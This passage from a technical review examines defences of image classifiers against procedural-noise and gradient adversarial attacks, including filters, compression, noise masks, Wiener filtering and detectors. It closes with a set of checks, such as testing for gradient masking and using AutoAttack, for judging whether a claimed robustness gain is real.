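Here d is the distance to the neighbour, v is the difference in value, and a and b set how quickly the weight falls. This noise can create a difference of at most 24 between two equal pixels. With b = 25, that difference multiplies the weight by 0.63, while a difference of 100 at the outline of an object multiplies it by 0.0003. The filter therefore smooths the noise but leaves the outline sharp.

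They also used a denoising autoencoder, a network that learns to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. These are VGG-19's accuracies on CIFAR-10 under Worley noise:

| Defence | 50 points | 100 points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.4% | 68.7% |
| Bilateral filter | 86.0% | 86.0% |
| Denoising autoencoder | 86.9% | 87.3% |

Both defences also left accuracy at about 86% under simplex noise. The size of that gain is less certain because the paper reports identical undefended simplex results for VGG-19 and another network, which looks like a copying error. The autoencoder's results may also depend on which noise it was trained on, which Yan and colleagues don't specify.

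They suggest that filters fail on ImageNet because it has so many classes, but the scale of the noise is a simpler explanation. Averaging over three pixels preserves 99% of the contrast in stripes that repeat every 40 pixels, the lattice step of their simplex noise on ImageNet. It preserves only 33% if the stripes repeat every 4 pixels, the step on CIFAR-10. A small filter would therefore barely change the ImageNet patterns. Adding the fine pattern to ImageNet pictures would show which explanation is right, because the number of classes would stay the same.

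*On the Limitations of Denoising Strategies as Adversarial Defenses* (2020) describes an experiment that applied denoising to the adversarial noise alone, as if the defender could separate it perfectly from the picture, so the picture was not damaged. Even when denoising eliminated most of the perturbation, robustness remained unsatisfactory.

### Compression and random resizing

Yan and colleagues also tested ready-made defences from RealSafe, a robustness benchmark. The first four defences in this table change the input. The last two change the network or its training. The figures are accuracies on ImageNet in per cent:

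| Defence | Gaussian noise | Perlin | Simplex, 4D | Worley, 100 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Inception v3) | 78.0 | 53.4 | 73.3 | 32.3 |
| JPEG compression | 77.1 | 55.5 | 70.4 | 34.4 |
| Fewer brightness levels | 65.8 | 55.4 | 67.6 | 45.3 |
| Random resizing and padding | 75.1 | 52.0 | 68.9 | 31.9 |
| RandMix (another randomised defence) | 53.3 | 41.3 | 49.3 | 35.8 |
| Feature denoising inside the network | 64.2 | 63.4 | 63.3 | 63.3 |
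| Ensemble adversarial training | 74.1 | 64.7 | 71.5 | 55.9 |

JPEG compression mainly discards fine detail, so it does little to broad patterns. It raised accuracy by about two points against Perlin and Worley noise and lowered it by three against simplex noise. Yan and colleagues call JPEG effective against universal perturbations, but it raised accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 points against four others they tested. On CIFAR-10, JPEG compression lowered ResNet-56's accuracy by a further 6.6 points under Perlin and simplex noise and by 7.9 points under Worley noise.

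Reducing the number of brightness levels can erase noise or amplify it. With eight levels, 36.4 apart, a pixel value of 100 is rounded to 109. Noise of +12 changes the pixel to 112, which is also rounded to 109, so the noise disappears. Noise of −12 changes it to 88, which is rounded to 73, so the difference grows from 12 to 36. This may explain why the defence gained 13 points against Worley noise but lost 12 under Gaussian noise, which hardly affected the undefended network.

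Feature denoising gave almost the same accuracy under every kind of noise. It was the best defence against Worley noise and the second best, after ensemble adversarial training, against Perlin noise. But its 64.2% accuracy under Gaussian noise suggests that it makes the network much less accurate on ordinary pictures, and under simplex noise it was ten percentage points less accurate than the undefended network.

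The simplex test was unusually easy. The undefended Inception v3 was 73.3% accurate under simplex noise here, but only 49.4% accurate in Yan and colleagues' attack experiment. The two experiments were supposed to use the same noise settings, but their software and pretrained models differed. The gains and losses within the table are therefore more reliable than a comparison with the earlier attack results.

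### Denoising pictures that CiPer has altered

CiPer adds or subtracts a filter residual. Subtracting the residual probably blurs the image, and most denoising filters blur it further.

Agarwal and colleagues found in 2020 that wavelet denoising made the attack more effective. It lowered the accuracy of the deeper of their custom networks on CIFAR-10 under CiPer-S from 67.8% to 61.7%.

A wavelet denoiser separates a picture into coarse and fine parts and removes fine differences below a threshold. In the simplest version, it describes two neighbouring pixels by their mean and half their difference. The following example starts from stripes that alternate between 100 and 130, applies CiPer-S with a three-pixel average and φ = 0.5, and then removes half-differences below 8:

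| Stage | Pixel values | Half-difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 100, 130 | 15 |
| Original after denoising | 100, 130 | 15 |
| After CiPer-S | 110, 120 | 5 |
| After CiPer-S and denoising | 115, 115 | 0 |

The denoiser would have preserved the original stripes, but the attack weakened them below the threshold, so the denoiser removed what remained.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried three other defences:

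- Bilateral filtering keeps strong outlines but smooths weak ones, so it could erase edges that CiPer-S has already softened.
- Total variation denoising looks for a picture u that stays close to the input x but has smaller differences between neighbouring pixels. It minimises ½·‖u − x‖² + λ·(sum of the absolute differences between neighbours), where a higher λ gives a flatter picture.
- Defense-GAN replaces the input with the most similar picture that a generator network can produce. If the generator can't reproduce the details of an object, the classifier loses them too.

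Their results don't show how much of the remaining error these defences cause themselves, because the table repeats the clean accuracy of the undefended network instead of giving the accuracy on clean pictures after denoising. If, for example, wavelet denoising alone lowered clean accuracy from 88.5% to 80%, it would account for 8.5 of the 26.8 points lost, and the attack for the other 18.3.

Sharpening might repair some of the damage from CiPer-S, but it would probably worsen the damage from CiPer-P, which already exaggerates edges, so the defender would have to know which version of the attack was used.

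### Adding noise as a defence

A gradient attack fits its perturbation to one exact input, so added noise may stop it from working. Random self-ensemble, a defence of this kind, adds random noise inside the network during training and use, then averages several outputs. It did well in Yan and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, with accuracy between 85% and 86% under Perlin, simplex and Worley noise. PGD adversarial training did about equally well. Because the self-ensemble network was trained with noise, the result isn't evidence for adding noise to an ordinary classifier.

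Tang and colleagues added a Perlin pattern to the input of their noise-trained EfficientNet-B0. They call this pattern a mask, although it covers nothing up. If I is the picture, G the Perlin pattern and H the network, the output is

H(min(I + G, 1))

The minimum prevents pixel values from exceeding white, which is 1 on this scale. They computed the attacks on the noise-trained network without the mask and measured these accuracies on ImageNet:

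| Network | FGSM | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Noise-trained, without mask | 14.80% | 0.00% |
| Noise-trained, with mask | 27.80% | 22.74% |

The mask disrupts some perturbations, but most still work. The noise-trained network classified 67.59% of pictures correctly when they carried only Perlin noise. If the mask resembles that noise, PGD turned about two thirds of those correct classifications into errors.

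The table also doesn't show what happens if the attacker knows about the mask, because the PGD perturbations were fitted to the unmasked network. An adaptive attack could include the mask when computing the gradient. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that the protection is weak compared with ensemble adversarial training.

The masked network was not tested against Perlin noise, the main attack it was meant to stop. The mask would add to the attacker's pattern. If the two are independent and equally strong, their combined root-mean-square strength is about 41% higher than either alone, and the network may not have been trained on noise that strong.

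Tang and colleagues report, without giving figures, that the mask lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 and didn't stop attacks. This may be because its images are small, which leaves fewer pixels from which to recognise an object once noise has disturbed them.

#### Removing the added noise with a Wiener filter

Fei Wu, Wenxue Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Wiener Filter and Natural Noise to Eliminate Adversarial Perturbation*, added noise to disrupt the perturbation and then filtered the picture to reduce both. An adaptive Wiener filter smooths even areas more than detailed ones. Its standard form is

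new value = m + (x − m) · max(0, s² − n²)/s²

where x is the old pixel value, m and s² are the mean and variance in the window around it, and n² is the expected variance of the noise. Suppose m = 100, x = 120 and n² = 64. In a fairly even area with s² = 80, the filter moves the pixel to 104. Beside an outline with s² = 1,600, the pixel stays at about 119.

With the Wiener filter, adding multiplicative noise, which changes bright pixels more than dark ones, gave 93.9% accuracy on adversarial examples. Adding Gaussian, Poisson or salt-and-pepper noise gave 75–81%.

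The study used Inception-v4, ResNet-v2 and VGG16. When the attacks ignored the defence, accuracy was 90–98%, depending on the attack and the network. When they took it into account, accuracy fell to 63–82%. A comparison with other defences gave these accuracies:

| Defence | FGSM | Carlini–Wagner attack | Defence-aware attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 65.6% | 71.9% | 11.6% |
| APE-GAN (a network that removes perturbations) | 50.9% | 73.9% | 0% |
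| Cropping, total variation and patch replacement | 71.5% | 70.5% | 0% |
| Smoothing filter | 89.6% | 85.2% | 32.6% |
| Added noise and Wiener filter | 94.9% | 91.7% | 53.2% |

The new method did best in every column, but it scored over 40 points lower against the informed attack than against FGSM. Two of the other methods failed completely.

Several of the attacks, including Carlini–Wagner, search for the smallest change that causes an error. The resulting image is often only just past the boundary between two labels, so a slight further change can restore the original label. Procedural noise is not tuned to stop just past the boundary, so it does not have this weakness.

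Fei Wu and colleagues also justify the added noise by observing that adversarial perturbations are scattered irregularly. Perlin bands are regular, and the Wiener formula suggests that many would survive the filter, though the study didn't include procedural attacks. If the filter's window lies entirely inside a broad band at 116, the local mean is also 116, so the pixel doesn't change. If the window covers equal areas at 84 and 116, the variance is 256, and with n² = 64 the filter keeps three quarters of the noise.

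### Detecting the noise first

A detector avoids some of the damage that filters and masks do to clean pictures, because the system can treat only suspicious ones differently. Tang and colleagues combined a Perlin noise detector with their ensemble-trained Inception v3. A decision tree, which makes a short series of yes-or-no choices, uses the outputs to reach the final label. They call this a stacked solution:

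| System | FGSM | PGD | Perlin noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble-trained network | 76.6% | 73.5% | 20.6% |
| The same network after Perlin training | 75.9% | 72.9% | 73.6% |
| Stacked system | 76.6% | 73.5% | 73.6% |

The stacked system matches the better of the two networks in every column, which suggests that it uses the noise-trained network for pictures with Perlin noise and the original one for the rest. However, Tang and colleagues mention only the original network and the detector as inputs to the tree.

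If it does work this way, the detector must be almost perfect. With 95% of the noisy pictures going to the right network, the expected accuracy under Perlin noise would be

0.95 × 73.6 + 0.05 × 20.6 ≈ 71.0%.

To reach 73.6% after rounding, the system would have to send at least 99.9% of them to the right network. Tang and colleagues don't report the detector's own accuracy or its false alarms on clean pictures. They also didn't test faint Perlin noise or another type, such as simplex noise, which the detector might miss. The possible benefit is small, since the noise-trained network alone was within 0.7 points of the stacked system on every attack.

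#### One detector for natural and artificial examples

A detector for a single kind of noise misses the others. In the 2022 study that tested detectors on filter residuals, Agarwal and colleagues also asked whether a detector trained on artificial adversarial examples could recognise natural ones.

The natural examples were the unaltered photographs of ImageNet-A. DenseNet-121 classifies only about 2% of them correctly, according to *Natural Adversarial Examples*, which introduced the dataset.

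A shared detector could be useful even without an attacker. If it flags a photograph that the classifier would almost certainly mislabel, the system can ask a person to check it. But detectors trained on ImageNet-A did only moderately better than guessing on pictures altered with filter residuals, so what they learned only partly carried over.

In ordinary use, false alarms could outnumber attacks. Suppose one picture in 1,000 is adversarial, and the detector catches 90% of these but also flags 5% of harmless pictures. Among 100,000 pictures, it would catch 90 attacks and raise 4,995 false alarms, so more than 98% of its alarms would be wrong. Rejecting every flagged picture would affect far more ordinary users than attackers. Sending flagged pictures to a second network would do less harm, provided that network is also accurate on clean pictures.

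## Checking a claimed gain in robustness

A defended classifier may score higher under attack because it has become harder to fool. But the score can also rise because the attack was weak or resembled the training noise. Some defences even stop the attacker's method from working without removing the errors that a better method would find. These checks help to tell the cases apart:

| Check | Reason | Sign of failure |
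|---|---|---|
| 1. Measure clean accuracy before and after | The defence may cause more errors on ordinary pictures than it prevents | A drop of several points, or no comparable network without the defence |
| 2. Repeat the test with random ±ε noise | Any noise of that strength might have the same effect | Training on random noise gives the same gain |
| 3. Search for the worst pattern | An attacker can choose among many patterns | Accuracy falls far below the result for random patterns |
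| 4. Hold out a whole noise family | An attacker can switch to noise that wasn't in the training set | After training on Perlin noise, no gain on Gabor noise, Worley noise or filter residuals |
| 5. Attack the complete defence with gradients | The defence may only make the gradient useless | Accuracy near zero, or PGD causing fewer errors than FGSM or procedural noise |
| 6. Repeat at another image size | The same texture can look quite different on a small picture | A gain at one size only |

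### Clean accuracy

Papers on defences usually give the defended model's clean accuracy but rarely that of a comparable ordinary model. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) looked up the missing figures for 186 adversarially trained models. The 30 ImageNet models averaged 73.1% on clean images, 8.5 points lower than ordinary networks with the same architecture. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8, the average gap was 7.6 points. More than half of the CIFAR-10 comparisons used a related architecture because no figure existed for the exact one.

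Whether a model appears to gain or lose accuracy can depend on the baseline. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 24 visible changes. On clean pictures, it was 3.4 points more accurate than the ResNet-50 they trained without augmentation, but about four points less accurate than a normally trained ResNet-50.

The best baseline is a network trained in the same way as the defended one but without the noise. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned EfficientNet-B0 on Perlin noise for two epochs, so the matching baseline would be the same network fine-tuned for two epochs on clean images. Without that comparison, readers can't tell whether some of the six-point drop in clean accuracy came from the fine-tuning itself.

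Whether such a drop is worth accepting depends on how often attacks occur. Perlin training cost about 6 points on clean pictures and gained about 25 on pictures with Perlin noise. If a share q of all pictures carries the noise, the defence reduces the total number of errors only when

25q > 6(1 − q), or q > 0.19.

Nearly one picture in five would have to be an attack. A developer might still accept the loss if an error under attack does much more harm than an ordinary error.

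### Random noise of the same strength

Random noise is a control for both attacks and training. If training on Perlin noise raises accuracy under Perlin noise by 25 points, and training on random noise raises it by 20, only five points of the gain depend on the Perlin pattern.

Two kinds of noise with the same budget can differ in strength. If a Perlin pattern's sine passes evenly through its cycle, its root-mean-square change is ε/√2, or 11.3 for ε = 16, compared with 16 for random ±16 noise. Random ±16 noise is therefore a stricter baseline for testing a Perlin attack, but random ±11.3 noise is fairer for comparing training methods.

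Another option is to match disturbances by how much they lower accuracy. In *Adversarial and Natural Perturbations for General Robustness*, Gulshad, Metzen and Smeulders (2020) adjusted a ten-step gradient attack and six everyday disturbances, including blur, Gaussian noise and wave-like distortion, until each lowered an ordinary network's accuracy by 10 points. They then trained networks on one kind of disturbance and tested them on the others, using five image datasets. Training on elastic warping, waves or occlusion helped more against unfamiliar disturbances than training on Gaussian noise did.

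Gulshad and colleagues also report better accuracy under the gradient attack, but matching the damage made this test very easy. The attack lowered their ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy only from 87.9% to about 78%. At the usual budget of 8, gradient attacks reduce an undefended CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to almost zero. A gain against the weaker attack is therefore poor evidence of protection against the stronger one, and a robustness figure is hard to interpret without a budget.

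### The worst pattern

Tests with random patterns measure average damage, but an attacker looks for the most harmful pattern. In *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) built attacks that use gradients to search for harmful fog, snow and Gabor noise. Their fog comes from the diamond-square algorithm, which graphics programs use to draw cloudy textures from random numbers. The fog attack adjusts these numbers to make a chosen wrong label more probable. The Gabor attack adjusts the orientation, bandwidth and other properties of the kernels.

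The random versions hardly affected the classifiers, but the optimised ones caused confident errors. The optimised snow had fainter flakes than the random snow, so a developer who tested only heavy random snow could miss an error that much lighter optimised snow would cause.

Gradient search doesn't work well for every formula. Sehwag and colleagues plotted the loss against the settings of several image changes and found many separate peaks, where a gradient search easily gets stuck. They instead tried 50 random settings and used the worst one. Bayesian search is another option when there are only a few parameters.

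The tester should continue any search until searching further barely changes the classifier's accuracy. Kang and colleagues repeated their attacks with 50 steps instead of 200 and got nearly the same accuracies, so 200 steps were probably enough.

A test with several attacks should also combine their results picture by picture, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) recommend in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*. As with the input-specific evasion rate, a picture then counts as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack.

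### A noise family held out of training

#### Optimised attacks

Kang and colleagues tested networks on six kinds of attack that they had kept out of training: fog, snow, Gabor noise, elastic warping, changes to JPEG coefficients, and changes with a limited sum over all pixels. They used 100 of the ImageNet classes and tried each attack at six strengths, because a network can appear to resist weak warping and still fail when the warping gets stronger. The score for one attack is

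100 × (sum of the network's six accuracies) / (sum of the six best accuracies from adversarial training against that attack).

A score of 100 means that the network does as well as networks trained specifically for the attack. These are the results for ResNet-50 after adversarial training with different pixel budgets:

| Training budget | Clean accuracy | Score against pixel-budget attacks | Average score on the six held-out attacks |
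|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 79.8% | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

The network trained with a budget of 4 did better on the held-out attacks than the one trained with a budget of 16, and was nine points more accurate on clean pictures. Someone who tested only with pixel budgets would choose the network trained with a budget of 16.

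Training against a single attack gave an average of at most 50.7 on the held-out attacks, reached with an attack that limits the sum of squared pixel changes. Training against both this attack and the pixel-budget attack took twice the computation and raised the average only to 50.9. Networks trained against one of the held-out attacks scored above 80 on that attack, so adversarial training can produce resistance to each of them, but resistance learned from other attacks doesn't carry over well to them.

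The study also tested Patch Gaussian, a form of noise training that adds Gaussian noise to small areas of the training pictures. A network trained this way scored 5.2 against optimised Gabor noise, compared with 4.9 for an ordinary ResNet-50. Scores are relative to the best adversarially trained networks, which averaged 61.5% accuracy across the six strengths, so these two correspond to average accuracies of 3.2% and 3.0%. AugMix scored 11.1, or about 7% accuracy. Patch Gaussian helped more against fog, raising the score from 15.8 to 23.9.

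This is strong evidence that training on independent pixel noise doesn't protect against a well-chosen Gabor pattern. It doesn't show whether training on Perlin noise would. The attacks were also meant to produce one particular wrong label, so an attacker who accepts any error should do even better.

#### Random corruptions

Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021), in *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, asked whether training methods that do well on ImageNet-C also help with different corruptions. They wrote 30 new corruptions and chose the ten that differed most from those in ImageNet-C, while keeping the average difficulty for an ordinary network about the same. Perlin noise was among the ten.

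The table gives ResNet-50's error rates in per cent. "Learned noise" comes from the version of Rusak and colleagues' noise generator in which neighbouring pixels vary together.

| Training | ImageNet-C | New corruptions | Perlin noise alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.1 | 57.7 | 34.3 |
| AutoAugment | 55.0 | 55.7 | 33.8 |
| Patch Gaussian | 49.3 | 56.6 | 34.6 |
| AugMix | 49.2 | 52.4 | 32.4 |
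| Learned noise | 48.8 | 53.9 | 35.2 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 41.0 | 48.3 | 30.6 |

Patch Gaussian reduced errors by 8.8 points on the old corruptions but by only 1.1 on the new ones. Learned noise kept a little under half of its gain on the new corruptions. On Perlin noise, both methods did slightly worse than ordinary training. Five networks that don't rely mainly on augmentation showed no consistent loss on the new corruptions, so the new corruptions aren't simply harder.

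Mintun and colleagues explain the loss by how much the training edits resemble the test corruptions. To measure this, they apply an edit t to many pictures and record the average change f(t) in a network's last hidden layer. The distance between a training method and a corruption is then

minimum over training edits a of ‖f(a) − average f(c)‖

where c runs over random versions of the corruption. They trained networks on 512 combinations of nine simple edits. For 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, error rates rose clearly with the distance, with a rank correlation above 0.6.

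The formula uses the nearest training edit, not the average one, because a few similar examples are enough for a network to do well. In one experiment, a network did well on impulse noise (scattered bright and dark pixels) even when only a tiny share of its training pictures contained it.

Leaving a named noise out of training is not enough to show that a network resists unfamiliar noise, because the training images may contain something similar. Solarising, which inverts bright pixels, helped with impulse noise because both put bright pixels into the picture. Some of the Perlin patterns in Tang and colleagues' training set probably looked almost like independent pixel noise. If a network trained on them resisted Gaussian noise, that would be little evidence that it resists other procedural patterns.

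Mintun and colleagues propose splitting the corruptions themselves into training, validation and test sets. For procedural noise, a developer could train on Perlin noise, choose settings with simplex noise, and run one final test on Gabor noise, Worley noise and filter residuals. If the final test were also used to choose settings, it would no longer measure robustness to corruptions unseen during development.

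### Attacking through the defence

PGD needs a gradient that points towards higher loss. Gradient masking occurs when a defence makes this gradient useless, so PGD fails even though small perturbations that cause misclassification still exist. Athalye and colleagues call gradient masking "obfuscated gradients" when the defence's design causes it, and they describe three forms.

**Steps and rounding.** A defence that reduces a picture to eight brightness levels gives the same output for pixel values of 100 and 101. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient is zero too. The attacker can run the real rounding step when computing the output but pretend, when computing the gradient, that this step changes nothing. If g is the defence and F the classifier's loss, the approximation is

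gradient of F(g(x)) ≈ gradient of F, taken at the point g(x).

This works because g(x) looks much like x. The same method gets through JPEG compression, and it should also work on a median filter.

**Randomness.** If the defence adds a random mask, the gradient for one mask may be wrong for the next. The attacker averages over many masks at each step. For the Perlin mask of Tang and colleagues, this means computing

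(1/k) · sum over i = 1 to k of ∇ₓ J(θ, min(x + δ + Gᵢ, 1), y)

with k freshly drawn patterns Gᵢ, where δ is the perturbation so far. Suppose the gradient at one pixel is 3, −1, 2, 2 and −1 for five masks. The average is 1, so the attacker raises the pixel, whereas relying on a single mask would have lowered it in two cases out of five. Athalye and colleagues found that ten samples per step were enough against one randomised network.

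Some defences run a long optimisation before classifying a picture, which can shrink the gradient to almost nothing or make it extremely large. The attacker can rewrite the problem or replace the optimisation with a simpler computation when computing gradients.

These are adaptive attacks, designed with knowledge of the defence. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Their attacks broke six of these completely and one partly. Random resizing and padding had kept 32.8% accuracy in its designers' strongest test. An attack that averaged over the random changes reduced this to 0% with a budget of about 8, even though it counted as successful only if it worked in all ten trials. Defense-GAN, which was partly broken, kept 55% accuracy on handwritten digits. PGD adversarial training, which did not rely on obfuscated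 gradients, kept 47% on CIFAR-10.

Five results suggest that a defence masks gradients:

- One-step attacks cause more errors than many-step attacks.
- Black-box attacks cause more errors than white-box attacks.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling finds errors that gradient attacks miss.
- A larger budget doesn't cause more errors.

A defence can show none of the five signs and still mask gradients. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) makes this point about defences that inject random noise, such as the Perlin mask. PGD caused more errors than FGSM on the masked network, so the first sign was absent. But only an attack averaged over masks would show how much of the 22.74% accuracy remains.

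### AutoAttack, RobustBench and the 73.5% figure

Researchers choose the number of steps, the step size and the starting points for PGD, and a poor choice makes a defence look strong. AutoAttack removes these choices by fixing the settings of its four white-box and black-box attacks. *RobustBench* reports that a large study using AutoAttack lowered almost all the robustness figures it rechecked.

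The RobustBench leaderboard applies AutoAttack to every model with the same images and perturbation budgets. Its entry rules exclude models that use randomness or run an optimisation loop, because such defences often only hinder gradient-based attacks. These rules would exclude the Perlin mask. The leaderboard also accepts results from adaptive attacks, especially when AutoAttack flags a robustness figure as possibly too high.

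For ImageNet, the budget is 4 out of 255, a quarter of the usual budget for procedural noise. Bunzel reports a mean accuracy of 46.7% under AutoAttack for the 30 adversarially trained models on the list. The highest accuracy is about 64% according to a chart caption, but other captions in the paper contain errors, so this figure is only approximate.

These figures cast further doubt on the 73.5% PGD accuracy that Tang and colleagues report, without attack settings, for their ensemble-trained Inception v3. AutoAttack is usually somewhat stronger than PGD alone, but that difference can hardly explain why an older network would beat the best specialised models by nearly ten points.

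In their own results, the same network was only 20.6% accurate under Perlin noise, which requires no gradients. At equal budgets, a working white-box PGD attack should cause at least as many errors, because it can change every pixel freely. Either the PGD attack was weaker or less informed, or the network masks its gradients.

Other evaluations count against a strong white-box result. Athalye and colleagues left ensemble adversarial training out of their study because its designers had claimed only black-box security, which fits the weak white-box PGD results that Ford and colleagues noted. The 73.5% therefore almost certainly doesn't measure resistance to a strong white-box attack at a normal budget. Running AutoAttack on the saved network with a budget of 4 would settle this.

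### Another image size

A comparison of ImageNet with CIFAR-10 can't isolate the effect of image size, because the classes differ too. Sehwag and colleagues kept the images at 224×224 pixels and compared ImageNet with a ten-class version of it. Ordinary networks averaged 21.4% accuracy under the 24 attacks with 1,000 classes and 33.2% with ten. The network for the ten classes was smaller, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled, but it suggests that the number of classes matters even when image size is constant.

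The missing experiment would use the same classes but smaller images, for example 64 and 32 pixels instead of 224. The tester would retrain the network at each size and generate the noise in two ways, once with the same lattice spacing in pixels and once with the spacing reduced in proportion to the image. If the defence works only with proportional spacing, it depends on the noise's scale relative to the objects.

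This test isn't fair for some patterns. Sehwag and colleagues avoided CIFAR-10 because even mild blur or weather effects can badly distort its small images. People should therefore label a sample of the altered images at each size.

### Three defences against the checks

| Check | Tang and colleagues: Perlin training | Agarwal and colleagues: CiPer retraining | Sehwag and colleagues: coarse-noise augmentation |
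|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy before and after | Partly: only after, and only for EfficientNet-B0 | Unclear | Yes, but with a weak baseline |
| Random noise at the same budget | No | Unclear | No: other noise types, but not at equal strength |
| Search for the worst pattern | On the original network; unclear after training | Unclear | Yes: worst of 50 |
| Held-out noise family | No | Partly: the opposite version of the attack, which still worked | Yes: small gains on other noise, none on weather |
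| Gradient attack through the defence | Yes for the trained network (0% under PGD); no for the mask | Unclear | Yes, on ten classes: 0% with a budget of 2 |
| Another image size | Partly: the mask failed on CIFAR-10, without figures | Unclear | No |

The clean-accuracy and gradient results for coarse noise come from networks trained on all 24 changes, because Sehwag and colleagues don't report figures for coarse noise alone. Coarse noise, clouds and fog remained among the most damaging changes even after training.

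The CiPer result is informative despite the gaps, because the retrained network failed a mild version of the held-out test in which only the sign of the residual changed.

One experiment could fill most of the gaps in the evidence on Perlin training. It would fine-tune three copies of EfficientNet-B0 for the same length of time, one on clean pictures, one on random noise and one on Perlin noise. It would then test each copy on clean pictures and on the worst Perlin, Gabor and Worley patterns at a stated budget. Each copy needs only two epochs of fine-tuning, so the search for the worst patterns would probably take most of the computing time.
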